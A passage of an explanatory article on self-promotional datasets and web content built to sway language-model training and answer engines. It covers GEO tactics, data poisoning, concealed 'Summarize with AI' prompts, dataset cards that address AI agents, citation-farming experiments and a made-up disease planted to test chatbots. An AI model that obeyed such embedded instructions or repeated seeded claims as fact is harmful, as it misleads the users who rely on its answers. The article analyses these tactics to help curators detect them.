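# Self-Promotional Research Corpora Aimed at Language Model Training and Retrieval

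## What self-promotional corpora are and how they reach an AI answer

A self-promotional corpus is a body of text or data that someone publishes so that language models will repeat the publisher's claims, terms or name. It may be one web page or a dataset of thousands of files. Common forms include company blogs, glossaries and preprints (papers released before, or without, peer review). The content may be true, and many publishers are open about what they are doing, but others hide who paid for a text or invent the facts in it. Influencing an AI answer can take little effort. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes how a joke ranking on a personal website appeared in answers from Google and ChatGPT within 24 hours.

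Invented examples show the range of self-promotional corpora. A bakery posts its opening hours in a format that software can easily read. The bakery gains if people believe the hours, and it is also the best source for them. An organisational psychologist coins the term "handover fog" and publishes a definition, a glossary and 500 question-and-answer pairs that use it. The psychologist is the authority on what the term was meant to mean, but not on whether the phenomenon exists or whether anyone else uses the term.

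A payroll-software company publishes "The ten best payroll tools" and puts its own product at the top. This listicle makes claims about nine competitors as well as the publisher, which has an incentive to skew the comparison. In another example, a supplement seller's page cites a 240-patient clinical trial at a named hospital, but no such trial took place.

All four publishers benefit from being believed, so that alone doesn't distinguish the bakery from the supplement seller. They differ in how well placed each is to know whether its claim is true, how far the claim depends on a comparison with others, and whether there is anything real behind it. All four may also engage in seeding, which means placing text where a model's training crawl or search tool is likely to find it. The crawl and the search tool are separate routes by which text can reach an answer.

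### Through training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Most of that collection usually comes from the web, but developers discard most web text while preparing it. Few developers show this process in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of documents at each step.

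The team started from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web. The snapshots ran up to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracted the readable text from each page. Filters then removed blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

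Deduplication then reduced the number to 9.7 billion. The procedure removes exact duplicates and pages that differ only in a header or footer, so a company that seeds one press release on fifty sites will lose nearly all the copies. But fifty articles that make the same claim in different words should mostly get through, because the procedure compares wording and ignores who is behind the articles.

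A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team had trained it to favour text resembling explanations, instructions and chatbot conversations, so a tidy glossary probably has a fair chance of scoring well. The score also affects how often a text appears in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the data and repeat the top 5% seven times. The model then learns from this data by adjusting its internal numbers to predict the text better. None of the steps the team describes for web pages tests whether a statement is true.

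Preprints can enter training data through a separate crawl for PDFs. The Olmo 3 team started its PDF crawl from academic sites and paper repositories, and academic documents made up 13.6% of the pretraining mix, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia and Wikibooks. To filter out marketing, the team dropped PDFs in which spam or search-optimization keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words, but this would not catch a promotional paper written in ordinary academic prose.

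### Through retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. An answer engine is an AI system that does this on the web. It searches, reads pages and returns one written answer, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with search switched on, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results.

The engine may first decide whether to search the web, and often it does not. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites a test by Schulte and colleagues in which 57.8% of ChatGPT runs never activated web search. In those runs the model relied only on its training, so no newly published page could have affected the answer.

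If the engine does search, a model may break the question into several simpler queries, a step in the typical workflow described in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023). A search index returns candidate pages. According to *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the system commonly gathers these candidates using quick signals such as keywords, then ranks them by a finer measure. For instance, it may turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. The model receives only the top few pages, writes the answer from them and attaches citations.

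That cutoff is abrupt. Where an engine passes on five pages, the sixth contributes nothing, and as Wen and colleagues point out, a slight change in a page's score can carry it across the line. Martinez breaks down a source's overall chance of a citation like this:

P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose an engine runs a search for 40% of questions on some topic, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in half of the cases where it retrieves it. The page then appears in 2% of answers, but a consultant could truthfully quote the 50% figure to a client.

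### How the two routes compare

Content reaches answers much faster through retrieval than through training. A page can affect answers within a day, as Germain's did. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its web training text stopped at the end of 2024 and its dedicated copy of Wikipedia was from March 2023.

Training takes longer than retrieval to bring a claim into a model's answers, but the effect lasts longer. Taking a page down does not remove its claims from a model that has already learned them, and older crawl snapshots may carry the page into the next model's training data. Retrieval can use a page only while it is online and the engine keeps selecting it, and engines change their selections quickly. Martinez reports an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which only 18% of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

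Users have some chance of noticing a promotional source that reached an answer through retrieval, because the answer normally links to it. But Germain told Scientific American that people rarely click, and the linked page may not support the claim. In a 2023 audit of four answer engines, cited by Martinez, about a quarter of citations failed to support the statements they accompanied. When a model has learned a promotional claim in training, an answer that repeats it usually has no link, and the claim is mixed with everything else the model has learned. Outsiders can look for the origin only if the developer has published the training data.

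Correction also works differently for training and search. Site owners control crawlers through robots.txt, a file listing which automated visitors may read which pages. OpenAI uses one crawler for training (GPTBot) and another for search (OAI-SearchBot), so a publisher can allow one and block the other. Its search system takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change in the file. Anthropic makes a similar division. Blocking its training crawler signals that the site's "future materials" should stay out of training, but doesn't remove what the company has already collected. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that fixing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch.

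Only the publisher can use these controls, however. A competitor that the payroll company treats unfairly in its listicle cannot edit the company's robots.txt, but it can complain to the answer engine's operator or publish its own page and hope the engine retrieves that too.

### From search engine optimization to GEO

Website owners have spent decades on search engine optimization (SEO), adjusting pages so that search engines rank them higher. In November 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues coined the name generative engine optimization (GEO) for the corresponding practice of changing or placing content so that AI answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. Marketers also sell it as answer engine optimization (AEO).

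Optimizing a page for answer engines overlaps with optimizing it for search engines, since the page still has to be found. A search engine returns a list of links, and a site's visibility is roughly its position in that list. An answer engine returns a single synthesized text, in which a source might supply the opening claim, half a sentence near the end, or nothing. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measured visibility partly as the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the source, giving earlier sentences more weight. They reported that rewriting pages increased visibility by up to 40%.

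Synthesized answers remove some of the context that used to help readers judge this kind of material. Someone who sees "The ten best payroll tools" in a list of search results also sees whose website it is on, with rival pages above and below. In a synthesized answer, the engine has already chosen which sources to use. Wen and colleagues call this a loss of contestability, because users can inspect the sources an engine cites but not the ones it passed over or why. Advertising labels also tend to disappear, because the promotion now sits inside a review or forum post that the engine treats as evidence.

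Commercial GEO involves much more than improving a client's website. According to Wen and colleagues, providers use language models to generate many phrasings of the questions customers might ask, then write text to match each one so that an engine will retrieve it. They also add text meant to raise the client's position in the answer once the engine has retrieved the page. They post the results on outside platforms that a given engine cites often, such as Reddit, and query the live engines repeatedly to see what worked. A reader may then find three sources that agree without knowing that one agency wrote them all.

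### Promotion and poisoning

Data poisoning is the planting of text in training data to make a model behave in ways its developers and users would reject. Security researchers extend the idea to documents that an engine retrieves. Some attacks aim to break the model, for example by making it respond to certain phrases with nonsense. But Graf and colleagues also consider an adversary who wants a model to produce particular claims, narratives or recommendations, a goal that a marketing campaign could share. For their experiments, they wrote short texts that read like marketing, favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, on grounds like reliability, safety or cost.

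Honest and dishonest promotion can reach an AI answer by the same technical route because the software processes text without any information about motives. A crawler copies an honest product page and a dishonest one in the same way, and a similarity score is higher for whichever page is closer to the question. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish benign from malicious actors by the constraints they accept. Both seek exposure, but the malicious ones are willing to fabricate statistics and endorsements to get it.

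Honest promotion differs from poisoning in intent, truthfulness and disclosure. An honest promoter wants the model to pass on something the promoter believes, while a poisoner wants it to mislead the people who rely on it. Outsiders can rarely observe intent directly, but they can often check whether a cited trial exists and whether a page names its author and sponsor. Martinez proposes tests like these and adds that a document should inform its readers and contain no hidden commands to the model. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report of such commands in "Summarize with AI" links, where concealed prompts steered assistants toward recommending particular companies.

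The bakery meets every criterion, and so does the psychologist, provided that the glossary says who coined the term. The supplement seller fails on truthfulness, which signing the page would not fix. Other cases are harder to classify. An agency that posts accurate praise for a client under invented customer names is truthful about the product but deceives readers about the source. A founder who sincerely overrates the company's software on the company's own blog is mistaken but does not hide who is speaking. It seems best to keep the word "poisoning" for knowing falsehoods and hidden instructions, and to call the agency's work covert advertising. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that catches fabricated evidence will not catch paid praise that is true.

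Google allows websites to try to appear in AI answers, but not by deceiving people or manipulating the system. On 15 May 2026, Google (2026) published a guide to optimizing websites for the AI features in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported that the company clarified on the same day that its existing spam policies extend to AI responses. Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as an example of spam.

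### Three questions for anyone judging such material

Data curators, answer engine developers and careful readers all have to work out whether the material reaches the model, whether it changes the model's output, and whether it deserves to.

How far a self-promotional corpus reaches depends on crawls, filters and search rankings, and people can estimate its reach by tracing the text through them. To establish that the corpus changes a model's output, they need to compare answers produced with and without it. Measuring the model can't show whether the corpus deserves its influence, because that depends on the facts about its subject, such as payroll software or clinical trials.

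Whether a text reaches a model, whether it changes the model's answers, and whether it deserves to be repeated are separate questions. The psychologist's glossary might enter a training set and make no detectable difference. The bakery's new hours deserve repeating, but a model that learned the old ones and does not search will keep giving those. The invented trial could reach an answer engine and change its advice. When the payroll company advertises itself as "the tool that ChatGPT recommends", it gives customers evidence of its influence, when they wanted to know whether the product is good.

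## Recognising a self-promotional dataset, archive or reference site

Publishers of self-promotional corpora often explain what they did and why in blog posts or on dataset cards (the description pages that accompany shared datasets). The four cases below come from a building firm, a travel-safety site, a pair of travel writers and a literary archive. All four contain something useful to other people, which is partly why this material is hard to judge.

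### Four corpora and the reasons their publishers give

Zaragoza AB, a small construction firm in Helsingborg, Sweden, released the Swedish Construction FAQ in April 2026. The dataset contains 503 question-and-answer pairs in Swedish and English on subjects such as building permits, renovation tax deductions and hidden defects. An account called DecDEPO built it for the firm. *Distributing an open dataset across 12 platforms in one day*, also by DecDEPO, describes how the dataset spread so quickly.

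DecDEPO first put the files on GitHub, a code-hosting site, along with llms.txt, a file that points language models to the dataset's official description. It then uploaded the dataset to Zenodo, an open research repository, which automatically issued a DOI. A DOI is a permanent identifier that shows someone has registered an item, not that the item is correct. Because DecDEPO got the DOI early, every later copy could include it. It put those copies on Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and datasets), on the data-science site Kaggle and in a Python package. DecDEPO also created six entries in Wikidata, a public database that anyone can edit: one for the firm, one for the FAQ and four for companion datasets. The last step in the method is to return to each platform and add links to the other eleven. The rollout took 36 hours, was mostly automated and used no paid advertising.

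DecDEPO says in *Building an Open Bilingual Q&A Dataset for Swedish Construction Law* that it released the dataset because open training data contains very little Swedish construction law. It also says that it already uses the answers in its own customer chatbot and had no business reason to keep them closed. In *How I put my open dataset on the Wikidata knowledge graph*, DecDEPO says that AI companies read from Wikidata and that adding the dataset there made more difference than its other steps. The improvements listed in that post are new links between the firm's own pages and a way to monitor backlinks, and the post reports no change in any AI answer.

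Much of the content is practical. Zaragoza AB's *Radon & moisture damage* (2026) gives the Swedish reference level for radon in homes, 200 becquerels per cubic metre, and cites the building rules and public health guidance behind it. An answer in Zaragoza AB's *Fireplaces & wood burning* (2026) explains that a new stove requires a notification to the municipality, then adds that Zaragoza AB handles this. Across those two pages and a third on costs, 5 of 29 answers mention the firm.

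The travel site tabiji used only one platform, Hugging Face, and its aim was more explicit. Its owner, who writes the blog Zonted, noticed that a neglected data feed on the site had received 4,667 requests in eight days, 83% of them from a Meta crawler and only 60 from human visitors. The owner concluded that a lasting place in the training data mattered more than being fetched for one answer, and uploaded everything, a total of 8,799 records, including 6,498 destination profiles, 396 city guides to tourist scams and 208 government travel advisories.

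Zonted states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral source training data from Hugging Face, but supports this only with a screenshot of an unattributed recommendation. The owner says in the post that they don't know whether the upload worked, plan to watch for mentions in AI answers, and suggest asking again in twelve months. About a month after the upload, the Hugging Face page for tabiji showed 74 downloads and one like.

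Samuel Jeffery and Audrey Bergner have published travel articles and videos for about 15 years. Samuel & Audrey Media Network's *Datasets & Public Archives* lists 16 datasets across eight platforms. Some could help people who have no interest in the publishers. For example, one pairs the creators' own Spanish and English transcripts of 643 videos, which are useful for training translation systems. The page attributes the project to a lifelong habit of collecting and organising, and lists its intended users as developers, researchers, language engineers and "algorithms crawling for structured ground-truth data".

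Three of the 16 datasets cover the publishers' own standing. Two collect citations and media mentions, and one records commercial partnerships since 2010. A related Zenodo deposit, Samuel & Audrey Media Network's *Academic Citations & Institutional Authority Ledger* (2026), contains 61 citation records and offers AI models "click-verifiable proof of authority". Even if each citation is real, the network chose which ones to include, and a dissertation that mentions a travel blog does not necessarily endorse it.

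The Crimson Hexagonal Archive, the most unusual of the four, has deposited theoretical papers, literary works and records of AI behaviour on Zenodo, many under the name Lee Sharks. Its *Hugging Face Dataset Work Plan v3* (2026) proposes a classifier that would read each deposit and suggest which of the archive's "heteronyms" should be credited. Heteronyms are invented authors with their own subjects and styles, and the plan profiles more than a dozen. If the classifier is at least 85% confident that another heteronym fits, and a person agrees, the author would change on the Zenodo record and then on the related Wikidata entry.

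The plan gives two reasons for automating this. A classifier's results are repeatable, unlike an author's memory, and some heteronyms took shape only after the archive had published work that now seems to be theirs. The plan also discusses a hypothesis from the archive's own research that Google discounts material when all of it appears to come from one owner. It notes that after reattribution the archive would no longer look like a single-owner corpus by that measure, and calls this a "downstream effect, not motivation". Because the document is a plan, it doesn't establish that anyone made the changes or that Google applies such a discount.

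### What the "aeo" tag turns up on Hugging Face

These four publishers wrote about their methods at unusual length. A broader sample comes from Hugging Face, where some uploaders tag their datasets "aeo", for answer engine optimization. In August 2026, 25 datasets from 12 accounts were listed under that tag. Judging by their titles, they include a glossary about venture-capital deals, a study of plumbers' visibility in AI answers, and an "awards and brand authority" dataset from a farm business. Of the 19 with a row count, 14 have fewer than 100 rows.

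Few people download these datasets. Their download counts on Hugging Face, which cover the past month, ranged from 5 to 62, with a median of 22. Even these counts may overstate human interest. Four datasets from the account Pixel Office EU, each with three to eight rows, all had 22 downloads, and about two days later all had 27. Software that fetches everything in an account is more likely to produce this pattern than people choosing the datasets they need.

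A low download count is weak evidence that a dataset hasn't been used for training, since one download by a model developer would be enough. The tag doesn't indicate quality either, so judging a dataset requires opening it. The Hugging Face listing for the related tag "seo" has 59 datasets, including small files that look promotional, a well-known research benchmark for search, and a collection with 18,000 downloads.

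Authori (2026) advertises a dataset in the "aeo" listing as "authoritative" definitions for gold prospectors, structured for AI answer engines. The "terms" are mostly article titles, such as that of a guide to staking a mining claim in Nevada, and the definitions are the articles. Every row has an "authority score" of 100, so the query suggested on the dataset card, which sorts rows by this score, would have no effect. The card doesn't explain where the score comes from. Among the first 23 rows, the same guide to mineral claims in British Columbia appears four times. The articles may well be right about mining law, but the score doesn't help a reader judge whether they are.

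NerdOptimize (2025), a search consultancy in Bangkok, states much more directly in its dataset card that it built the dataset "so LLMs can learn/cite the brand".

### One owner behind many hosts

The Swedish Construction FAQ is on GitHub, Zenodo, Kaggle and Hugging Face. Anyone with an account can upload to these sites, so the copies show that the publisher distributed it thoroughly, but they are not evidence of wide adoption.

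Publishers have ordinary reasons to put the same material on several hosts. Programmers like a package that they can install with one command, and a research archive may outlast a small firm's website. Samuel & Audrey Media Network says that its copies exist for preservation, citation, discovery and research access. A reader can compare the publisher's name, the contact details and a few distinctive sentences on each host to find out whether they amount to one source. The Zaragoza AB copies are easy to identify because the firm puts its name on them, and the Python version, *zaragoza-construction-faq*, requires anyone who reuses the data to credit the firm. These copies are honest mirrors and count as one source.

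Different author names make the comparison harder. Writers used heteronyms for literary purposes long before language models (the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa had dozens), and the Crimson Hexagonal Archive openly describes its own. But a reader who opens a single record needs to be able to tell that its author and the author of the next record belong to the same archive. The planned dataset would help, because each row would keep both the original and the proposed name. If a Zenodo record displayed only the new name, the reader would have to find the archive's documentation. The classifier matches a text to a profile of subjects and vocabulary, so a confident result means that the text suits the persona, not that another person has examined the claims.

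### Links that lead back to the publisher

Following the DecDEPO method fully, with eleven links on each of twelve platforms, would produce 132 links, all between pages that the publisher filled in. References can also connect a publisher's own pages. One Zenodo record from Samuel & Audrey Media Network (2026) lists as references the network's website and its own copies on Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle. In *Partnerships and Media References Dataset*, Jeffery and Bergner (2026) likewise refer readers to their copies elsewhere, one of which has its own DOI, so a single dataset has two permanent identifiers.

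Research-data specialists also recommend linking copies together. FAIR Cookbook's *Registering Datasets in Wikidata* shows scientists how to create Wikidata entries for their datasets and link them to their authors. Cross-links help a reader find the newest version and the licence, so a curator can infer very little from them.

Readers can check a source by setting aside every link from pages its publisher controls and seeing what remains. Wikidata's public edit history shows which account created an entry. One step in Zaragoza AB's rollout could have supplied outside evidence. DecDEPO asked the maintainers of eight curated lists to add the dataset, and a maintainer who accepted would at least have looked at it. All eight requests were still open when DecDEPO wrote the post.

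### Coined terms that nobody else uses

411bz's *Glossary* (2026) offers "canonical definitions" for Answer Authority Engineering, a trademarked term that it credits to Robert Minchak. Some of its 25 entries explain standard ideas, such as cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Six carry a trademark sign, including "Ghost Authority Cloud". Mixing the two kinds could lead a reader or a model to treat the firm's product names as established vocabulary.

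Two definitions in the 411bz glossary conflict with existing usage. The glossary abbreviates Answer Authority Engineering to AEO, which marketers generally use for answer engine optimization. It also defines generative engine optimization as a "subset" of Answer Authority Engineering, although Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term without a parent discipline. A model that learned this second definition would misinform users about how the field is organised.

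Inspector Roofing, a contractor in Alpharetta, Georgia, has a written plan for promoting its own vocabulary. Under the heading "Own the Language", its *Roofing Near Me AI Visibility Study* lists branded concepts such as "Claim-Ready Roof File". The firm defines each term, connects it to something customers search for, attaches evidence, registers a release with a DOI and repeats the wording across websites, datasets and profiles. Its *software stack map* describes a repository that "teaches AI systems" this wording. In the study, the firm says it does not claim to own generic phrases and tells users not to invent service locations or fake local photographs.

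New terms are normal in any growing field, and each starts with a single user. Generative engine optimization was one such coinage, and other researchers took it up. To tell a new term from one that only its owner uses, a reader can search for it while excluding the owner's sites, mirrors and press releases, and look for other people who apply the term, measure what it describes or argue with it.

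Another check is whether an outsider could use the definition. The glossary from 411bz defines a "Citation Probability Score" as a number between 0 and 1 that combines five weighted quantities and updates every six hours. It doesn't give the weights, so two people scoring the same bakery would have no way to agree on a result. For now, the term names a feature of one firm's product. An answer engine could still repeat the definition accurately by attributing it to 411bz.

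### Research formatting without a method

DOIs, citation files and white papers make a dataset look like research. Packrift's *Dataset metadata* describes a company's corpus in five formats that researchers and search engines use, plus a draft for Kaggle. It also says that the release declares no open-data licence, so researchers lack clear permission to reuse the corpus. Inspector Roofing calls its study "research infrastructure, not a sales page", but its files include a marketing-strategy map and a table of "money keywords". The study's card explains how to classify and target searches, but reports no test of whether the approach changes what AI systems answer.

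This formatting is not suspicious in itself. It lets software find and read data, and publishing tools now generate much of it automatically. A dataset from a Swedish university language centre is closely comparable to the one from the building firm Zaragoza AB. *Swedish FAQ (mismatched)*, by Berdicevskis, documents 513 question-and-answer pairs in 50 categories, under the same licence as Zaragoza AB's 503. In the documentation sheet, Berdicevskis states that the answers have been shuffled and names the three public bodies whose websites supplied the questions, so readers can compare the dataset with those websites.

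A curator can look past a dataset's format for a description of where the data came from and what was done to it, then test some rows against that description. Zaragoza AB's *Costs & quotes* (2026) opens by saying that primary law and authoritative guidance support every answer, but four of its 15 answers cite only "Branschpraxis" (industry practice). One of these says that customers can often negotiate 5–15% off a quoted price. That might be true, but readers cannot look up "industry practice", and the firm sells the services in question. The radon answers from the same dataset cite rules that anyone can consult, so a curator who sampled only one of the two pages would misjudge the other.

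The Crimson Hexagonal Archive plan proposes to test whether a model degrades more slowly when it is trained on AI-assisted text with detailed records of origin, and it states what result would count against the idea. A reader can credit this research design, but the plan reports no findings.

### Text addressed to AI systems

Some publishers now address AI systems directly. In a dataset card, Samuel & Audrey Media Network (2026) includes a "Usage Note for AI Agents", which says the ledger below it contains 534 verified citations and media features. The network's *ai data manifest*, which lists its datasets for machines, marks the authority ledger "priority: CRITICAL".

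Much text addressed to language models is documentation. Programmers have long written instructions for other people's software, and a note on how to read a field can prevent errors. Such text is more suspect when it tells the model what to conclude and say instead of describing the data.

CityDB's *About this project* (2026) does both in one passage. CityDB sells safety information on 100 cities, and its page has a section addressed to language models. Most of that section is helpful and rather candid. It ranks the fields by reliability, advises checking hospital details before use, warns that the names of mayors and large employers go out of date, and says that an AI system co-wrote the entries. It also asks models to weight the dataset above raw scraped data and below official government sources, a judgement in which the publisher has an interest. Finally, it tells AI agents summarising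 the page to mention that "the dataset is available for purchase". An answer engine can use the reliability notes as claims about the data and ignore the sales request, because the user didn't make it.

CityDB labels this section openly, so a person can read it too, unlike the concealed prompts in "Summarize with AI" links that Wen and colleagues describe.

### Applying the signs to two datasets

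The tabiji and NerdOptimize datasets share the declared purpose of teaching language models their publishers' brands. Both are on Hugging Face with tidy fields and an open licence. They would be hard to tell apart by counting signs on a checklist.

Each row in the advisory section of the tabiji dataset gives a country, a risk level, the US State Department's advice and a link to the US government page. Many rows also link to a UK government page. Neither government has a stake in tabiji, and the rows use the governments' own terms. The rows contain no instructions to AI systems about what to recommend, although each includes a tabiji web address.

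One weakness is that the "combined" risk level in the first 26 rows matches the US level exactly, and the UK column holds at most a date and a link, with no advice. The label "combined" wrongly suggests that both governments contributed to the rating. All 26 rows date from 31 March 2026, and advisories can change within days, so anyone planning a trip should follow the link.

Under the method tabiji publishes for its scam guides, each entry needs a traveller's report, a press report and an official record such as an arrest or an embassy warning. The site works through one Bangkok scam as an example, with newspaper headlines and dates that a reader can look up. It says that AI tools write the first drafts, a named editor reviews them, and its only income is from its own travel books. Outsiders can't observe the editing, but they can check a sample of entries against the cited reports.

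The NerdOptimize dataset card lists customer profiles, services, case studies, frameworks and articles, and names the consultancy as publisher. The same text appears on DataHub, another data-sharing site. The card's research formatting includes suggested machine-learning tasks, such as text classification, but the card has no information on how the firm chose its case studies or whether any client confirmed them. The firm has been open about all this, so the material isn't deceptive, but it is mainly promotional because most of it is about the publisher.

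One way to see the difference is to consider how useful each dataset would be without its publisher's name. The travel advisories would be just as useful to a traveller. A list of an unnamed consultancy's services would be of little use to anyone, though some of the general articles might still be useful. NerdOptimize's dataset is a reasonable source on what the consultancy sells, but a poor one on whether its services work.

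## Checking citations, DOIs and preprints as signs of credibility

Citations, a DOI and a preprint page all make a text look like research. Each is some evidence of credibility, but usually weaker evidence than readers assume. Citations have been abused the longest, because universities reward people for collecting them. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed faculty at highly ranked universities and confirmed that they widely use Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine, to evaluate scientists.

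### The h-index and how to inflate it

Hirsch proposed the h-index, a common single-number summary of a researcher's citations, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. The h-index is the largest number h for which h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations, but there aren't five with at least 5. One famous paper barely raises the score, so a high h-index seems to require many cited papers.

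Someone can get a high h-index just by writing many papers that cite each other. If they write m papers and each one cites all the others, every paper has m − 1 citations and none has m, so the h-index is m − 1. Ten such papers give an h-index of 9, and a hundred give 99.

In 2010 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé created a citation record for an invented author, Ike Antkare. He used SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers, to make about a hundred documents that cited one another, and put them on the web for Google Scholar to find. Antkare's h-index reached 94, which ranked him 21st among the most highly cited scientists in one tool that used Google's data, ahead of Einstein. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas complained in *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013) that Google had done nothing about the weakness.

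Their own experiment needed no special software. They copied text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents, which they credited to an invented researcher, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador. Each document cited 129 of the group's papers, for an expected total of 774 citations. They put the files on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May.

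Robinson-García, the least cited of the three, went from 4 citations to 29 and from an h-index of 1 to 4, the maximum possible with the four papers involved. Delgado López-Cózar gained 435 citations, but his h-index rose only from 15 to 17, because six extra citations per paper don't affect the h-index when a paper is already well above the threshold or far below it. A few fakes therefore distort a short record much more than a long one. The team calculated that the fakes would also have moved one Spanish journal from 20th to 5th in the ranking of Spanish-language titles.

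The team published its results on 29 May, and two days later Google removed Pantani-Contador's papers. It also hid the three authors' profiles for some weeks without telling them. But an earlier test document, which the team had not yet mentioned publicly, stayed in the index for weeks longer. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues concluded that Google had reacted to the publicity and had not detected the fakes itself.

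Ignoring self-citations would have wiped out Antkare's score, but not the gains from Pantani-Contador, because those citations were made under a different author name.

Citation sellers also supply citations under other people's names. Ibrahim and colleagues found one such seller while studying about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles. They posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from it.

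*Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry* (Richardson, 2024) describes how another seller worked. The research-integrity investigator Nick Wise had found an advertisement with "before" and "after" screenshots of clients' profiles. The clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each. For most of them, the citations came from gibberish papers generated by Mathgen, a mathematical relative of SCIgen, under names such as Pythagoras and Galileo. The seller uploaded the papers to ResearchGate, a social network for academics, and waited for Google Scholar to index them. The papers later disappeared from ResearchGate, but Google Scholar kept the citations.

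Richardson and Wise repeated the procedure for Larry, a cat belonging to Richardson's grandmother. They generated 12 papers by "Larry Richardson" and 12 more that each cited all of Larry's. This should have given Larry 144 citations and an h-index of 12, but one of his papers got no indexed citations, so he ended up with 132 citations and an h-index of 11. The procedure took about an hour of manual work and a two-week wait.

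Google Scholar removed Larry's papers within a week of Richardson's post, but when Richardson checked on the day of the removal, the fake papers citing the seller's paying clients were still in its index. ResearchGate deleted the cat's profile soon after the removal.

The h-index is a doubtful sign of reputation even when nobody cheats. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) compares h-index rankings of highly cited researchers with the scientific awards they had won. In physics, the correlation fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The study covers only the 1,000 most cited people in each field, so the h-index may still separate an established physicist from a beginner.

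### Link farms, and which defences worked

Search engines met the same problem with links. PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that are themselves well linked. Its formula imagines someone who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there:

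score of a page = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (sum, over pages linking to it, of their score ÷ their number of links)

A page that nobody links to still gets a tiny amount, 0.15/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to collect these amounts and pass them on.

Suppose a farm has 100 pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back to all of them. If the target's score is T, each farm page scores u + 0.85T/100. The target then scores u + 0.85 × 100 × (u + 0.85T/100), which comes to 86u + 0.7225T. Solving for T gives about 310u, so the owner has multiplied the target's score by about 310 without links from anyone else.

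TrustRank, which Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed in 2004, changes where the score comes from. People first check a small set of reputable sites by hand. The random jumps then go only to those sites, so other pages get no score from the jumps. In the example, u becomes zero and the equation becomes T = 0.7225T, whose only solution is T = 0. Adding another thousand pages to the farm wouldn't change that. In their test, fewer than 200 hand-checked sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant part of the web.

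An honest new site also scores zero until a trusted site links to it, directly or through other sites. A spammer who buys a link on a reputable site, or sneaks one onto it, still gains some trust.

For citations, the nearest equivalent is an index that chooses its journals before counting citations, such as Scopus or Web of Science. This seems to have worked against the seller that Richardson studied. The advertisement mentioned Scopus, but Richardson and Wise found no evidence that the company had raised any client's count there. Journals in selective indexes have also manipulated their citation figures, as Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues acknowledge, so the defence is incomplete. But a cheat has to get past an editor, which is harder than uploading a PDF. Deleting fakes after someone publicises them has worked much less well in these cases.

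### Bixonimania, a disease invented to test chatbots

These experiments all tried to influence a score, but in 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team tested whether invented research could change what chatbots tell patients. Their fictional disease, bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature on 7 April 2026.

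The name "bixonimania" first appeared in mid-March 2024, in one of two posts the team wrote on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org, a server supported by the publisher MDPI. Preprints.org received the first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. Its abstract claims that the disease affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people and that software can detect it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May and claims to report a randomised trial.

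The authors don't exist, and the team left plenty of clues. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that Google Translate turns the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, into "the Lying Loser". The second preprint's full title ends by calling it an RCT "with an r-BS design". Its methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals", and it lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". According to Nature, at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

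Some errors in the trial report take a little more knowledge to spot. *Bixonimania* defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. It reports on people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", although that scale runs from I to VI. The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but a table lists fifty in each. Two of the references are articles from 2023 with bixonimania in their titles, but the team didn't begin to circulate the name until a year later.

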